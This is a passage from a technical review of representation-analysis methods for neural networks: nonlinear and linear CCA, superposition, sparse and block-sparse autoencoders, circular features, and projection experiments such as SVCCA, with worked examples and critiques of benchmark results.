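In simulations with ten hidden variables and correlations from 0.3 to 0.5, linear fits to deep CCA's outputs explained 99.4% of the hidden variables' variance. The results were nearly as good for four other families of distributions, including Poisson and gamma, for which the proof needs a similar condition. On rendered images of an object with seven hidden factors, where one network received colour images and the other greyscale ones, linear fits explained 97.8% of the variance. Han and colleagues also varied the ratio ρ_min/ρ_max². At least one direction was still recovered poorly when the ratio was below 1, and the errors fell quickly towards zero as it rose above 1. In the example with correlations of 0.9 and 0.7, this ratio is 0.86.

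The comparison covered seven trained methods but not linear CCA. If g and g′ were linear, linear CCA would recover the hidden variables for any nonzero correlations. It has no such guarantee when g and g′ are nonlinear. Nonlinear CCA is therefore worth considering when the layer's coordinates are a distorted version of simpler variables, but it is a poor choice when the layer and target are close to jointly Gaussian.

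The nonlinear method also needs far more data than linear CCA. Its explained variance passed 90% only at about 400,000 sample pairs. By Helmer and colleagues' rule of 50 samples per feature, linear CCA would need about 1,000 pairs if the ten variables on each side were visible. The comparison is rough because the accuracy criteria differ, but most of the extra data must be needed to learn to undo g and g′.

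The evidence is weaker when a summary has fewer outputs than there are modes, as it usually does. With seven outputs for ten hidden variables, deep CCA recovered only four directions accurately. The correlations were evenly spaced about 0.02 apart, which makes it hard to separate the seventh mode from the eighth.

### What is special about Gaussian variables

Alignment training, a common way to train networks without labels, trains an encoder to give similar outputs for two related views of the same thing, such as nearby frames of a video. A second term in the objective stops the encoder from giving every input the same output. If the n outputs are white, the average squared distance between the outputs for the two views is 2n minus twice the sum of their correlations. Minimising the distance therefore maximises this sum, as in nonlinear CCA, but with one function for both views.

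Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a version called LeJEPA, which also pushes the outputs towards a standard Gaussian distribution. They first assume independent Gaussian hidden variables that all have the same correlation ρ between views. The best encoder then recovers these variables up to a rotation or reflection. Redundant powers can't interfere in this case, because ρ is always larger than ρ².

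Their main result is a converse. If alignment with white outputs guarantees linear recovery, the hidden variables must be Gaussian. This assumes that the hidden variables are independent of one another, have the same distribution in both views, and change between views through added noise that doesn't depend on their current values. The proof uses the function of a hidden variable that is most predictable from one view to the next. This function always rises or always falls, but it is linear only if the slope of the log density is also linear, which is true only of Gaussian densities.

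The Gaussian is unique only within the stated class, so this result does not contradict Han and colleagues' results for gamma and Poisson variables, which assume a different kind of noise. Han and colleagues give both views a common part and add a separate part to each. The common part is more uncertain when a Poisson variable is large than when it is small, so the noise between views depends on the current value.

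Klindt and colleagues tested the theory by scrambling up to 1,024 hidden Gaussian variables with an invertible network. A linear fit from the scrambled observations explained between 73% and 78% of the hidden variables' variance. No linear summary of the observations, including one chosen by CCA, could do better. A linear fit from LeJEPA's outputs explained more than 99.9%. In a separate test that varied the distribution, recovery was best for Gaussian variables and worse for those with heavier or lighter tails.

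They also trained encoders on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they sampled pairs of joint angles from the Gaussian model, a linear fit explained up to 95% of the variance. For pairs of frames from the arm's actual movements, a linear fit from the angles to the outputs explained at most 50%. The outputs were more useful than this suggests, since a fit from the outputs to the angles explained 80% of the variance of one joint and 78% of the other at a separation of eight frames.

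At shorter separations, the encoder lost one of the joints. When the views were two frames apart, the joint angles had correlations of 0.999 and 0.996 between views, and a linear fit explained only about 1% of the second joint's variance. If the angles were Gaussian, a nonlinear function of the first angle could have a correlation of 0.999 squared, or 0.998, which is higher than the second angle's. At 16 frames, the correlations were 0.981 and 0.963, which just satisfies Han and colleagues' condition, and the linear fit explained 87% of the second joint's variance. Competition from nonlinear functions of the first angle is only one possible explanation for the loss, because the angles are not Gaussian and LeJEPA also penalises outputs with the wrong distribution.

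The two papers report different results for VICReg, another alignment method, which penalises correlated outputs and outputs with too little variance. It explained about 15% of the variance in Han and colleagues' Gaussian test and more than 99.9% in Klindt and colleagues' tests. The experiments used different data and encoders, so both numbers could be right, but an optimum that exists in theory may be hard to reach in practice.

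### An autoencoder that finds what PCA misses

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them, so it needs no target. With linear units, the best autoencoder is equivalent to PCA. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) work out what changes when a single hidden unit is nonlinear.

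The data consist of Gaussian noise in d dimensions plus signals along two hidden directions, u and v. In the main example, the signal along u is a standard normal number λ, and the signal along v is −√2 when |λ| is below its median and +√2 otherwise. The two signals are dependent but uncorrelated. The data are rescaled along v so that the variance there is the same as in a direction with only noise. The covariance matrix therefore contains no information about v, and PCA finds only u.

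The nonlinear autoencoder reconstructs each input as w·σ(wᵀx), where w is a vector of weights and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Training first pulls w towards u, as in PCA. Because λ² correlates with the signal along v, the alignment with u then pulls w towards v as well, so the final w overlaps with both u and v.

This depends on matching the nonlinearity to the data. ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, works in the example. The S-shaped function tanh fails because it treats positive and negative values symmetrically and its loss contains no term that links λ² to v. If the first dependence is between λ³ and v instead, tanh works and ReLU fails.

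Conde Mendes and colleagues then used the learned direction to predict the sign of an input's component along v. The linear autoencoder did no better than chance, while the successful nonlinear ones had much lower error. The linear autoencoder nevertheless reconstructed both training and new data better. Conde Mendes and colleagues prove that, for any direction w, linear projection reconstructs at least as well as the nonlinear unit. Choosing a summary by reconstruction error would therefore select the linear one, which misses v. The linear method also needed fewer samples to find u.

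The baseline is PCA, which doesn't use a target. With enough labels for the side of v, linear CCA would find v directly, because the projection onto v correlates with its own sign. The nonlinear autoencoder is useful when labels are scarce. Its encoder applies its nonlinearity to a single linear projection, wᵀx, so the gain, as with SAVE, comes from choosing a linear direction by a nonlinear criterion.

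### A fair budget for nonlinear summaries

Experiments often compare summaries with the same number of outputs. This is reasonable for linear summaries but can be meaningless for nonlinear ones, because a nonlinear function can encode several real numbers in one, for example by interleaving their digits.

We can instead limit the number of bits, as the information bottleneck does. A closely related approach scales each output to variance 1 and adds independent normal noise with a fixed variance v. Each output then has at most ½ log₂(1 + 1/v) bits about the layer, whatever function produced it. For v = 0.01, the limit is 3.33 bits. Interleaving still works, but the limit now applies to all the interleaved numbers in an output combined.

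For the Gaussian example with correlations 0.9 and 0.7, the bottleneck formulas give an upper limit on what any encoder could achieve with this noise:

| Noisy outputs | Bits about the target, linear CCA | Upper limit for any encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.168 | 1.419 |
| 2 | 1.647 | 1.655 |

Without noise, a nonlinear encoder with one output could keep all 1.684 bits. With noise, a one-output encoder can gain at most 0.25 bits over linear CCA, and a two-output encoder at most 0.01 bits. The redundant summary, made of the first mode and its square, would still keep less than 1.2 bits, so it remains a bad choice under the fairer budget.

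A third option is to limit how quickly the outputs can change as the activations change. This is suitable when the activations themselves are noisy, because a steep function amplifies the noise. Interleaving digits violates any such limit, since the output jumps when the first number passes from 0.4999… to 0.5. The penalty in kernel CCA is such a limit. It depends on distances between activation vectors, so rescaling the neurons changes the result, as in ridge-regularised linear CCA.

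These budgets don't guarantee that a summary is easy to read. Interleaved digits are useless to a linear probe even at a precision that preserves them. If readability matters, we also have to specify the family of predictors that will use the summary, as in the definition of usable information.

### Overfitting, and correlations that are all 1

Testing on held-out inputs reveals overfitting in both linear and nonlinear CCA, but it matters more for nonlinear CCA because flexible functions can fit almost any sample. Calibration by shuffling becomes slow, since we have to retrain the encoders for every shuffle. Han and colleagues report that their ten-variable simulations took about an hour on one graphics processor, so 200 shuffles would take more than a week. We also have less theory to rely on. *Directional Nonlinear Principal Components* (2026) notes that consistency results, which show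 that estimates converge to the right answer as the sample grows, exist for kernel PCA and linear autoencoders but are limited so far for nonlinear autoencoders.

Applying these methods to language models has a deeper problem that more data does not fix. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that standard transformers map different prompts to different activation vectors. The maximal correlation between the activations and any label that depends only on the prompt is therefore 1 at every layer, even where the network has done nothing to compute the label.

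The problem is worse when comparing two networks on the same prompts. Each layer's activations determine the prompt, so every function of one layer is also a function of the other. All the nonlinear correlations are therefore 1, and they can't be used to rank the modes. Han and colleagues exclude this case by requiring every correlation to be below 1. They illustrate the reason with two identical normal variables, for which x and (x² − 1)/√2 are equally good solutions.

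In practice, rounding and limited data prevent an encoder from reaching these correlations, so the ones it does reach depend on the kernel's width, the network's size and the length of training. These choices are part of the result, just as the family of predictors is part of any claim about a probe.

Nonlinear outputs are also harder to interpret. A linear direction has one weight per neuron, and we can reconstruct part of the layer by moving along a single vector. With deep CCA, we have another neural network to explain, and even in Han and colleagues' ideal case, its outputs may be an arbitrary rotation of the hidden variables. We therefore need linear CCA on the same held-out inputs as a baseline. If a nonlinear method does much better, we can check whether a few linear directions, chosen by a nonlinear criterion, keep the improvement.

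## Sparse and curved features in trained networks

Most of the non-Gaussian examples so far were artificial, so they don't show whether activations in trained networks are close enough to Gaussian for linear methods to work well. Research on trained networks suggests that their activations differ from Gaussian in two ways that covariances don't capture. Some features are rarely active and share the same dimensions, and others take values that lie along a curve.

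### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a layer represents, such as a dog's snout in an image. In the simplest model, each feature i has a direction wᵢ and a strength xᵢ, and the layer's activation vector is the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …. A layer with 100 neurons can have at most 100 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving overlapping directions to features that are rarely active together.

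Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 20 features into five numbers and then reconstruct the features. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The training loss weighted errors in some features more heavily than others. A network with a linear output kept the five most heavily weighted features, much as PCA would, however sparse the features were.

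With a ReLU on the output, the network still kept only five features when they were always active, but it stored more when they were sparse, at first by giving pairs of features opposite directions. Overlapping features interfere with one another, but a ReLU with a negative bias sets small interference to zero and lets large signals through. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

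### A thousand features in a hundred dimensions

A larger example shows why a linear analysis misses this. Suppose a layer has 100 dimensions and stores 1,000 independent features along random vectors of length 1. Each feature has strength 1 on 0.2% of inputs and 0 on the rest, so an average of two are active per input.

If W is the matrix whose columns are the 1,000 directions, the best linear readout of feature i explains a share wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ of the feature's variance. These shares sum to the trace of the 100-by-100 identity matrix, which is 100, so the average share is exactly 100/1,000, or 10%. This calculation does not depend on the probability of activation, so the average would be the same if every feature were active half of the time.

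A threshold does much better. When a feature is active, the projection of the layer onto its direction is 1 plus interference from the other features. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have an average squared dot product of 1/100, so the interference has a variance of about 999 × 0.002/100 ≈ 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. The feature is active on about 2,000 of every million inputs. A threshold of 0.75 would catch roughly 96% of these and raise about 50 false alarms. The thresholded output explains more than 90% of the feature's variance.

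The linear reader does badly because it passes on interference on every input, including the 99.8% where the feature is inactive. The feature's variance is 0.002, a tenth of the interference's. Making the features rarer reduces both variances in proportion, which doesn't help a linear reader but does help a threshold, because an active feature still contributes 1 while the interference shrinks.

If we replace each feature with an independent Gaussian variable of the same mean and variance, the layer's covariance matrix and its covariances with the features stay the same, so PCA and CCA give the same results as before. But no decoder can beat the best linear one when the features are Gaussian, so on average 90% of each feature's variance is now lost. We therefore can't determine from covariances alone whether a layer lets us recover nearly all of a feature's variance or only a tenth of it.

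The Gaussian information formula is also wrong here, but in the opposite direction. It converts a squared correlation of 10% into 0.076 bits, but a feature active on 0.2% of inputs has an entropy of only 0.021 bits.

### What CCA does with superposition

If the target consists of all 1,000 features, the layer is an exact linear function of it, so CCA returns 100 correlations of 1 and gives no basis for dropping any direction. If we keep 50 arbitrary directions, the average share of a feature's variance that a linear readout explains falls to 5%. The interference on an active feature rises to a standard deviation of about 0.20, which also makes thresholds less reliable.

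If we care about only ten of the features, however, CCA finds ten directions whose span contains the best linear reader of each one. A threshold works about as well on these readers as on the features' own directions, so reducing 100 numbers to ten loses hardly anything about the target. With superposition, a linear truncation therefore fails when the target is everything the layer stores, but not when it is a short list of known features.

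Even then, the correlations are misleading, because each of the ten is around 0.32, which looks weak. If the target also included a common property with a correlation of 0.5, CCA would rank that property first. Ranking by mutual information would also favour the common property, since a rare feature can supply very few bits. Someone who wants to detect a rare feature should make it the only target, then judge the direction by how well a threshold on it detects the feature.

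Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied how a network should divide its dimensions among features. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

which is also the squared correlation between the feature and the layer's projection onto wᵢ. In our example it is about 9%, slightly less than the best linear reader achieves. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so a network has to decide which features deserve them.

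For a small model that squares its activations, the paper works out exactly how best to divide dimensions among features. Features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable after rescaling it to mean 0 and variance 1. It is exactly 3 for a Gaussian variable, so Gaussian features would never share dimensions in this model. The network would give whole dimensions to the most important ones and ignore the others. The features in our example have a kurtosis of 498. By the paper's formula, one of them would have to be about ten times as important as the rest to get a dimension to itself.

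### Signs of sparse features in real networks

If whitened activations were Gaussian, their distribution would be the same in every direction, so no choice of axes would fit them better than another, and methods that search for sparse axes would have nothing to find. In practice, the sparse axes these methods find are often much easier for people to interpret.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews this evidence. In a 2012 experiment by Murphy and colleagues, people judged whether the words that scored highest on an axis belonged together. Precision was 46.33% for axes from a singular value decomposition and 92.33% for sparse axes. The two sets of axes predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, so the choice of axes affected interpretation much more than the amount of information in the numbers.

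The same review tests whether features add up as the simple model requires. In an image classifier, the activations for an image of an elephant plus those for an image of a pink ball were close to the activations for an image with both. Ten further examples gave a statistically significant result, but the same test on raw pixels did not. This supports the additive model, though ten examples are few.

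Sparse axes could also reflect structure in the data rather than anything the network learned. In an informal check, researchers searched for sparse features in a small language model, Pythia-70M, after randomising its weights. Most of the features followed no visible pattern, and the best ones responded to single words. The features from the trained model looked much better, so training must account for much of what these methods find.

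### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

The usual tool for finding such features is the sparse autoencoder. It computes feature strengths from a layer's activations, often for many times more features than the layer has dimensions, and reconstructs the activations as a sum of learned directions weighted by those strengths. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the number or strength of active features. The method needs no labels, but someone has to work out afterwards what each feature means.

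*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods detect a concept in text, using two sizes of Google's language model Gemma 2, two layers in each, and 500 concepts per layer. A language model wrote the test passages. The score is the probability that a random passage with the concept ranks above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Average score |
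|---|---|
| Difference between class means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Sparse autoencoder, best feature according to labels | 0.917 |
| Word counts, without the network | 0.914 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature with the matching description | 0.695 |
| First principal component | 0.652 |

For a binary label, partial least squares finds the direction given by the difference between class means. Estimating this direction took only 144 labelled examples per concept, and it beat the sparse autoencoder even though the concepts came from the autoencoder's list of features. Supervised linear directions are therefore hard to beat when we know which concept we want to find.

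The two scores show that much of the autoencoder's problem was labelling. A good feature was usually available, but its automatically written description was of a different concept. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the other half of the benchmark, which tests whether changing a feature changes the output. With supervised selection and labelling, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method.

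The low score for PCA is weak evidence of how well PCA works as a summary. Wu and colleagues kept a single component and computed it only from passages that contained the concept, so nothing in the method would make it point towards what sets those passages apart. The score for word counts shows that most concepts could be detected without understanding the text, which is a reason for caution about the test itself.

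The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, 2025) tests PCA more fairly. It starts from a hypothesis about a variable that the network computes, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. It then replaces the part of a layer that supposedly holds this variable with values from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. One method, distributed alignment search, learns the best directions from such tests. The others start with neurons, principal components or sparse autoencoder features and learn which ones to replace. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for Gemma 2, averaged over layers.

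| Task and variable | Learned directions | Neurons | PCA | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-Easy), answer | 88 | 82 | 78 | 70 |
| Science questions (ARC-Easy), position | 76 | 63 | 64 | 54 |
| Simple multiple choice, answer | 95 | 84 | 57 | 73 |
| Simple multiple choice, position | 77 | 63 | 52 | 51 |
| Cities, continent | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 |
| Cities, country | 57 | 53 | 47 | 49 |
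| Cities, language | 62 | 54 | 50 | 53 |

PCA beat the sparse autoencoder on the science questions, by 8 to 10 points here and by 10 to 17 points on another model, Llama 3.1. The autoencoder was clearly better at finding the answer in simple multiple choice, but that task had only about 100 examples, which *MIB* suggests may have been too few to estimate the principal components well. The autoencoder also led by one to three points on the questions about cities. The paper's summary, that sparse autoencoder features did worse than every method except replacing the entire layer, is therefore harsher than its results. However, neither method beat plain neurons by more than a point in any row.

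Later entries to the benchmark did better by not relying on a single set of linear axes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from methods that used nonlinear functions during training. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) tested a mixture of factor analysers, which divides the activations into regions and fits each region with a separate Gaussian that has a few main directions. On simple multiple choice it beat sparse autoencoders by up to 15 points, and on Gemma it also beat PCA. This suggests that local covariances remain useful for describing activations, even where a single covariance matrix describes the whole layer poorly.

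### What a sparse reconstruction leaves out

Sparse autoencoders also lose information. In 2024 OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When its reconstructions replaced those activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

A common way of reporting how much information an autoencoder's reconstruction loses makes the amount look small. Suppose a language model has a prediction loss of 2, which rises to 12 if we set a layer's activations to zero and to 3 if we replace them with the reconstruction. The autoencoder is then said to have "recovered" 90% of the loss. But few changes to a network are as destructive as deleting a layer, and an increase from 2 to 3 can undo most of the benefit of training. The reconstruction may also omit the feature we care about.

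The learned features are not unique either. Barez and colleagues list several known problems, including duplicated features, features that never activate and features that change with the random starting point. PCA has none of these problems, although the signs of its components are arbitrary and components with equal variance are not uniquely determined. Its reconstruction is exact when we keep every component.

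### Features that lie on a circle

Some properties don't fit the pattern described so far, in which each feature has one direction and one strength. In 2024 Engels and colleagues reported that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week around one circle and the months around another.

Points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 have variance ½ in every direction of the plane, and so does a round Gaussian cloud of the right size. PCA uses only covariances, so it can find the plane but can't detect the empty centre that distinguishes the circle from the cloud.

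A circular feature is a smaller problem for a summary than superposition is, because a circle lies in a plane and two directions preserve it completely. Whether CCA keeps both directions depends on how we code the target. Suppose the seven days lie exactly on a circle in order. If the target has one coordinate per day, CCA finds two directions, each with a correlation of 1, and keeps the whole circle. If we instead number the days from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, the target still identifies each day, but it is a single number, so CCA can find only one direction. This direction explains 66% of the variance in the numbering and places Sunday between Thursday and Friday.

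If the activations are noisy, the two correlations fall below 1 but stay equal, so the choice of axes within the plane is arbitrary.

### Blocks instead of single directions

A sparse autoencoder tends to break a circle into many separate features, each covering a short stretch of it. Block-sparse featurisers address this by grouping directions into blocks. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, describe the basic version:

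1. A linear encoder turns the activations into blocks of, for example, 16 numbers each.
2. The method computes the length of each block, keeps the few longest and sets the others to zero.
3. A decoder reconstructs the activations from the blocks that remain.

The length of a block indicates whether a concept is present, and the position within the block indicates which version of it. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), the accompanying paper, explains that older neuroscience models used similar groups but discarded the position so that their response would be the same for every version.

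Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial activations made by adding points from known curved shapes. It recovered the shapes much better than a sparse autoencoder, even when they let the autoencoder use its best-matching features. They then trained the method on DINOv3, a vision model, and measured the effective number of dimensions in each of 32,000 blocks. Most blocks used two to four of their 16 dimensions, and few used more. One block traced the parts of an arch from its base to its top.

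Their measure, the stable rank, is effectively a block's total variance divided by the variance along its strongest direction. A circle has a stable rank of 2, and so does a shape with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 in three directions, so an average of two to four could hide some weaker dimensions. The method might also put two one-dimensional features in the same block if they often occur together. The results show that blocks describe DINOv3 well. They are weaker evidence that most of its concepts are truly multidimensional, and they cover only vision models.

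The clearest case is InceptionV1, an older image classifier with neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. Fel and colleagues found that a single block covered the whole range of angles. Some of its coordinates went through one cycle as the curve turned through 360 degrees, while others went through two or more. The two-cycle coordinates give the same response when a curve is rotated by 180 degrees, which explains why some neurons' responses repeat every 180 degrees.

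These extra cycles inflate dimension counts. Suppose a layer contains cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ and sin 2θ for an evenly distributed angle θ. The four numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so PCA gives four dimensions, and CCA between two such layers gives four modes. But the first two numbers determine θ, so without noise the other two add no information. They are redundant in the same way as the powers of a single mode in nonlinear CCA.

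### Many dimensions from a few inputs

A nonlinearity can create this kind of redundancy on a large scale. In *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics*, Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues (2025) distinguish a layer's activations from its pre-activations, the weighted sums to which its neurons apply their nonlinear function. The pre-activations can have few linear dimensions even when the activations have many.

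They prove this for a network whose neurons form a ring. Its state is a point moving around a circle, so the point's two coordinates determine every pre-activation. Each neuron outputs 1 if its pre-activation is positive and 0 otherwise. In the limit of many neurons, the variances of the principal components come in equal pairs, proportional to 1, 1/9, 1/25 and so on, and never reach zero. The first two components hold 81% of the variance, but SVCCA's usual 99% cutoff would keep 41 dimensions to describe one angle.

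The reverse inference, from the variances to the number of inputs, doesn't work. For d inputs and a rectifier raised to the power p, the paper conjectures that the variance of the n-th component falls as n^(−α), with

α = 1 + (2p + 1)/(d − 1).

Two inputs with a step function (p = 0) and four inputs with an ordinary ReLU (p = 1) both give α = 2, so we have to fit the nonlinearity to tell such cases apart.

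Schmutz and colleagues did this for recordings from the visual cortex of mice. They divided the neurons into two groups, used a neural network to compress the activity of one group to d numbers, and predicted the activity of each neuron in the other group by applying a rectifier to a weighted sum of these numbers. Without the nonlinearities, the method is reduced-rank regression. The table shows how many dimensions each version needed to reach 95% of the variance it could explain.

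| Condition | Nonlinear model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Moving stripes | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| No stimulus | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Natural images | 93.9 | 48.0 |

For moving stripes, the nonlinearity accounts for more than half of the apparent dimensions. For natural images, the linear model's smaller number of dimensions doesn't make it better, because it explained less of the variance overall. Schmutz and colleagues also conclude that a nonlinearity explains the high-dimensional activity without a stimulus, but a difference between 7.0 and 7.5 is weak support. Each session provided only a few thousand training examples, and the nonlinear fit can get stuck in a poor solution, so they don't rule out a low-dimensional model for natural images.

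In an artificial network, we can record the pre-activations directly. If CCA on a layer's activations gives many modes, the analysis is worth repeating on the pre-activations. Finding only a few modes there would mean that the nonlinearity produced most of the modes from a few underlying variables.

### Is a sparse code a summary?

A sparse autoencoder may describe a layer of 4,096 activations with 65,536 features. Some critics argue that this is the opposite of a summary, because a low-dimensional summary uses a fixed set of variables, fewer than the layer has, to determine the layer's state. Defenders reply that only a few features are active on any input, so each description is short.

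Both sides are right, because whether a sparse code summarises a layer depends on whether we count variables or bits. In the example with 1,000 features, the code has ten times as many variables as the layer, so it isn't a summary by the measure canonical truncation uses. But specifying which features are active takes only about 21 bits on average, or a fifth of a bit for each of the layer's 100 coordinates, so the code is an excellent summary if we count bits.

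The critics also object that the features a sparse autoencoder finds may not be the variables the network itself uses. Imagine a network that draws animals. Its first half turns a request into 50 numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its second half draws whatever those numbers describe. A sparse autoencoder trained on the middle layer might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because these combinations are common in the data. But the second half doesn't need the concept of a giraffe, and with the right numbers it could draw a unicorn even if nobody had ever requested one. The 50 numbers are the better description, and since they span only 50 dimensions, a linear method could find that space however many animals there were.

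Defenders of sparse methods answer that a language model is different because it performs thousands of tasks. A separate set of variables for each task would need far more dimensions than the layer has, but most of these variables would be irrelevant at any moment, since few texts involve both the height of an animal and the grammar of a Latin verb. The network can therefore reuse dimensions for different tasks, and its representation is sparse across tasks even if several variables are active together within each one. Block-sparse methods fit this picture better than ordinary sparse autoencoders because they allow a few blocks to be active at once and several numbers to vary freely within each block.

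A network might also use both descriptions. One part could look up facts about elephants by reading the elephant direction, while another reads size to judge whether something fits through a door. The elephant direction is a combination of the attribute directions, so the same activation vector can be written as a sum of either animal or attribute directions. The part that reads size has a small connection to every animal when we describe the layer by animals, and the part that looks up elephants has a connection to all 50 attributes when we describe it by attributes. Both descriptions reconstruct the layer perfectly, so we can't use reconstruction error to determine which one a later computation relies on.

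## Whether networks use the directions that are kept

We can't tell from activations alone which directions the rest of a network relies on. We have to change the layer and see what happens to the output. The most direct experiment reduces the layer to k directions:

1. Choose the directions on one set of inputs.
2. On new inputs, compute the k projections and rebuild the full activation vector from them, leaving everything else at its average value.
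3. Run the rest of the network on the rebuilt vector without retraining it.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of the intact network.

The result also depends on how we rebuild the vector, as in the toy layer. In the earlier example with shared noise, the canonical projection is s = h₁ − h₂. An orthogonal projection rebuilds the centred activations as h₁ = s/2 and h₂ = −s/2, while the best linear reconstruction is h₁ = s and h₂ = 0. If a later neuron computes h₁ + h₂, its value is zero on every input under the orthogonal projection and s under the best linear reconstruction.

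### The SVCCA experiments

In 2017, Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and used SVCCA to find the directions in each layer that correlated best between the two. They kept only the first k of these directions in a pooling layer or in one of two fully connected layers near the output. With 25 directions in a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512. Keeping random neurons or the most active ones instead required a much larger k for the same accuracy.

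The useful directions were combinations of neurons rather than single neurons. The first 20 directions gave better accuracy than a version of the same projection restricted to the 100 most relevant neurons, so the 20 directions must involve more than 100 neurons in total, or at least five each on average.

Neither comparison shows how well k random directions would do, which could be better than expected. Suppose the centred activation vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the weights that separate two classes in a linear output layer. Projecting onto 25 random directions out of 512 shrinks the difference between the two class scores to about 5% of its original size on average, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The predicted class depends only on which score is larger, so if the scores have no constant terms, the right class still scores higher in about 99% of random draws.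 A small loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a particular choice of directions unless random ones do clearly worse.

The leading principal components would be another useful comparison. SVCCA starts with PCA, so without this comparison we can't tell whether the CCA step contributed anything.

Raghu and colleagues also used the directions to compress a network. The compressed network reduces a layer's n activations to k numbers, then multiplies those by a smaller weight matrix than the original. In one case, they reduced each of the last five layers before the output to 35% of its size with hardly any loss of accuracy. They estimate that the number of weights falls to about k/n of the original, but this leaves out the weights of the reducing step. If the original matrix is square, a reduction to 35% leaves 70% as many weights in total, unless the reducing step can be merged into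 the previous layer.

Comparing each layer with the network's own logits, the class scores it converts to probabilities, gave better compression than comparing it with a second network. This makes sense because the aim was to preserve the output. But CCA with ten logits gives at most ten modes, so correlation with the logits can't explain the choice of most of the 179 directions kept (35% of 512 neurons).

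Choosing directions by their correlation with a second network can keep several times more directions than are needed to reproduce the output. In a smaller experiment, Raghu and colleagues trained networks to compute four simple functions of one number, then projected a 200-neuron layer just before the output onto the leading SVCCA directions. With 30 directions, the output looked very similar to the original. But if the output layer is linear, as is usual in regression, projecting onto the span of its four weight vectors reproduces all four outputs exactly.

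### Fifteen components and ten classes

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, ran the projection test with PCA on the last layer before the output in three image classifiers. The task was again CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when each classifier used only the leading principal components.

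| Network | Intact accuracy | Components for 95% of variance | Change with these | Change with 9 | Change with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 86.84% | 16 | −0.04 | −0.15 | −2.79 |
| ResNet34 | 85.90% | 14 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −2.08 |
| DenseNet121 | 88.37% | 15 | +0.02 | +0.03 | −3.24 |

Yadav concludes that the networks need only 14 to 16 components out of 512 and that most dimensions are noise. Yadav measures a layer's effective dimension as (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances of its principal components. The effective dimension can't exceed the number of neurons, yet added noise raised it to about 676 in DenseNet121, so the figure of 512 can't be right for that network.

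The numbers 14 to 16 come from the 95% variance cutoff, but nine components, one less than the number of classes, are enough to maintain accuracy. With eight, accuracy falls by two to three points.

The output layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, and the predicted class depends only on the differences between scores. With C classes, at most C − 1 of these differences are independent, so projecting the activations onto the C − 1 directions that determine them leaves every prediction unchanged. This is true of any layer followed directly by a linear classifier, however many neurons it has and even if the network is untrained.

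The experiment shows that in these trained networks, the nine directions with the most variance are nearly the same as the nine the classifier needs. This fits neural collapse, a known pattern in which the activations for each class gather around their average late in training. The ten class averages span at most nine dimensions once we subtract the overall mean. PCA therefore works well at this point in a classifier, and CCA with the class labels would probably find much the same space.

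None of this applies to earlier layers, because later nonlinearities can use many more directions than there are classes. It doesn't apply to language models either. Their output layer scores tens of thousands of words or parts of words, while the layer before it has only a few thousand neurons, so the limit of C − 1 directions doesn't exclude any directions. The same would be true of ResNet18 if it were trained on 1,000 classes, because the limit would be 999, more than its 512 neurons.

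Yadav also added random noise to the same layer. In ResNet18, this raised the effective dimension from 9.8 to about 229 but lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, as we would expect if the classifier ignores most of the directions in which the noise varies. Yadav calls the PCA projection an improvement in geometry and takes the two experiments together as evidence that effective dimension has a causal effect on accuracy in both directions. But the projection left accuracy almost unchanged, so it shows only that the network can do without the discarded components.

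### Why correlation with a target does not show use

The toy layer with activations A, B and C is an extreme case. Even with the network's output as the target, CCA would drop A and B, which the network uses, and keep C, which it doesn't use.

A direction can also determine the output on a few inputs and still have a low correlation with it overall. Suppose a feature is active on one input in a thousand and always makes the output 1, while on all other inputs the output is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The correlation between the feature and the output is 0.03, so a truncation would probably drop the feature. Average accuracy would hardly change, but the network would get half of those rare inputs wrong.

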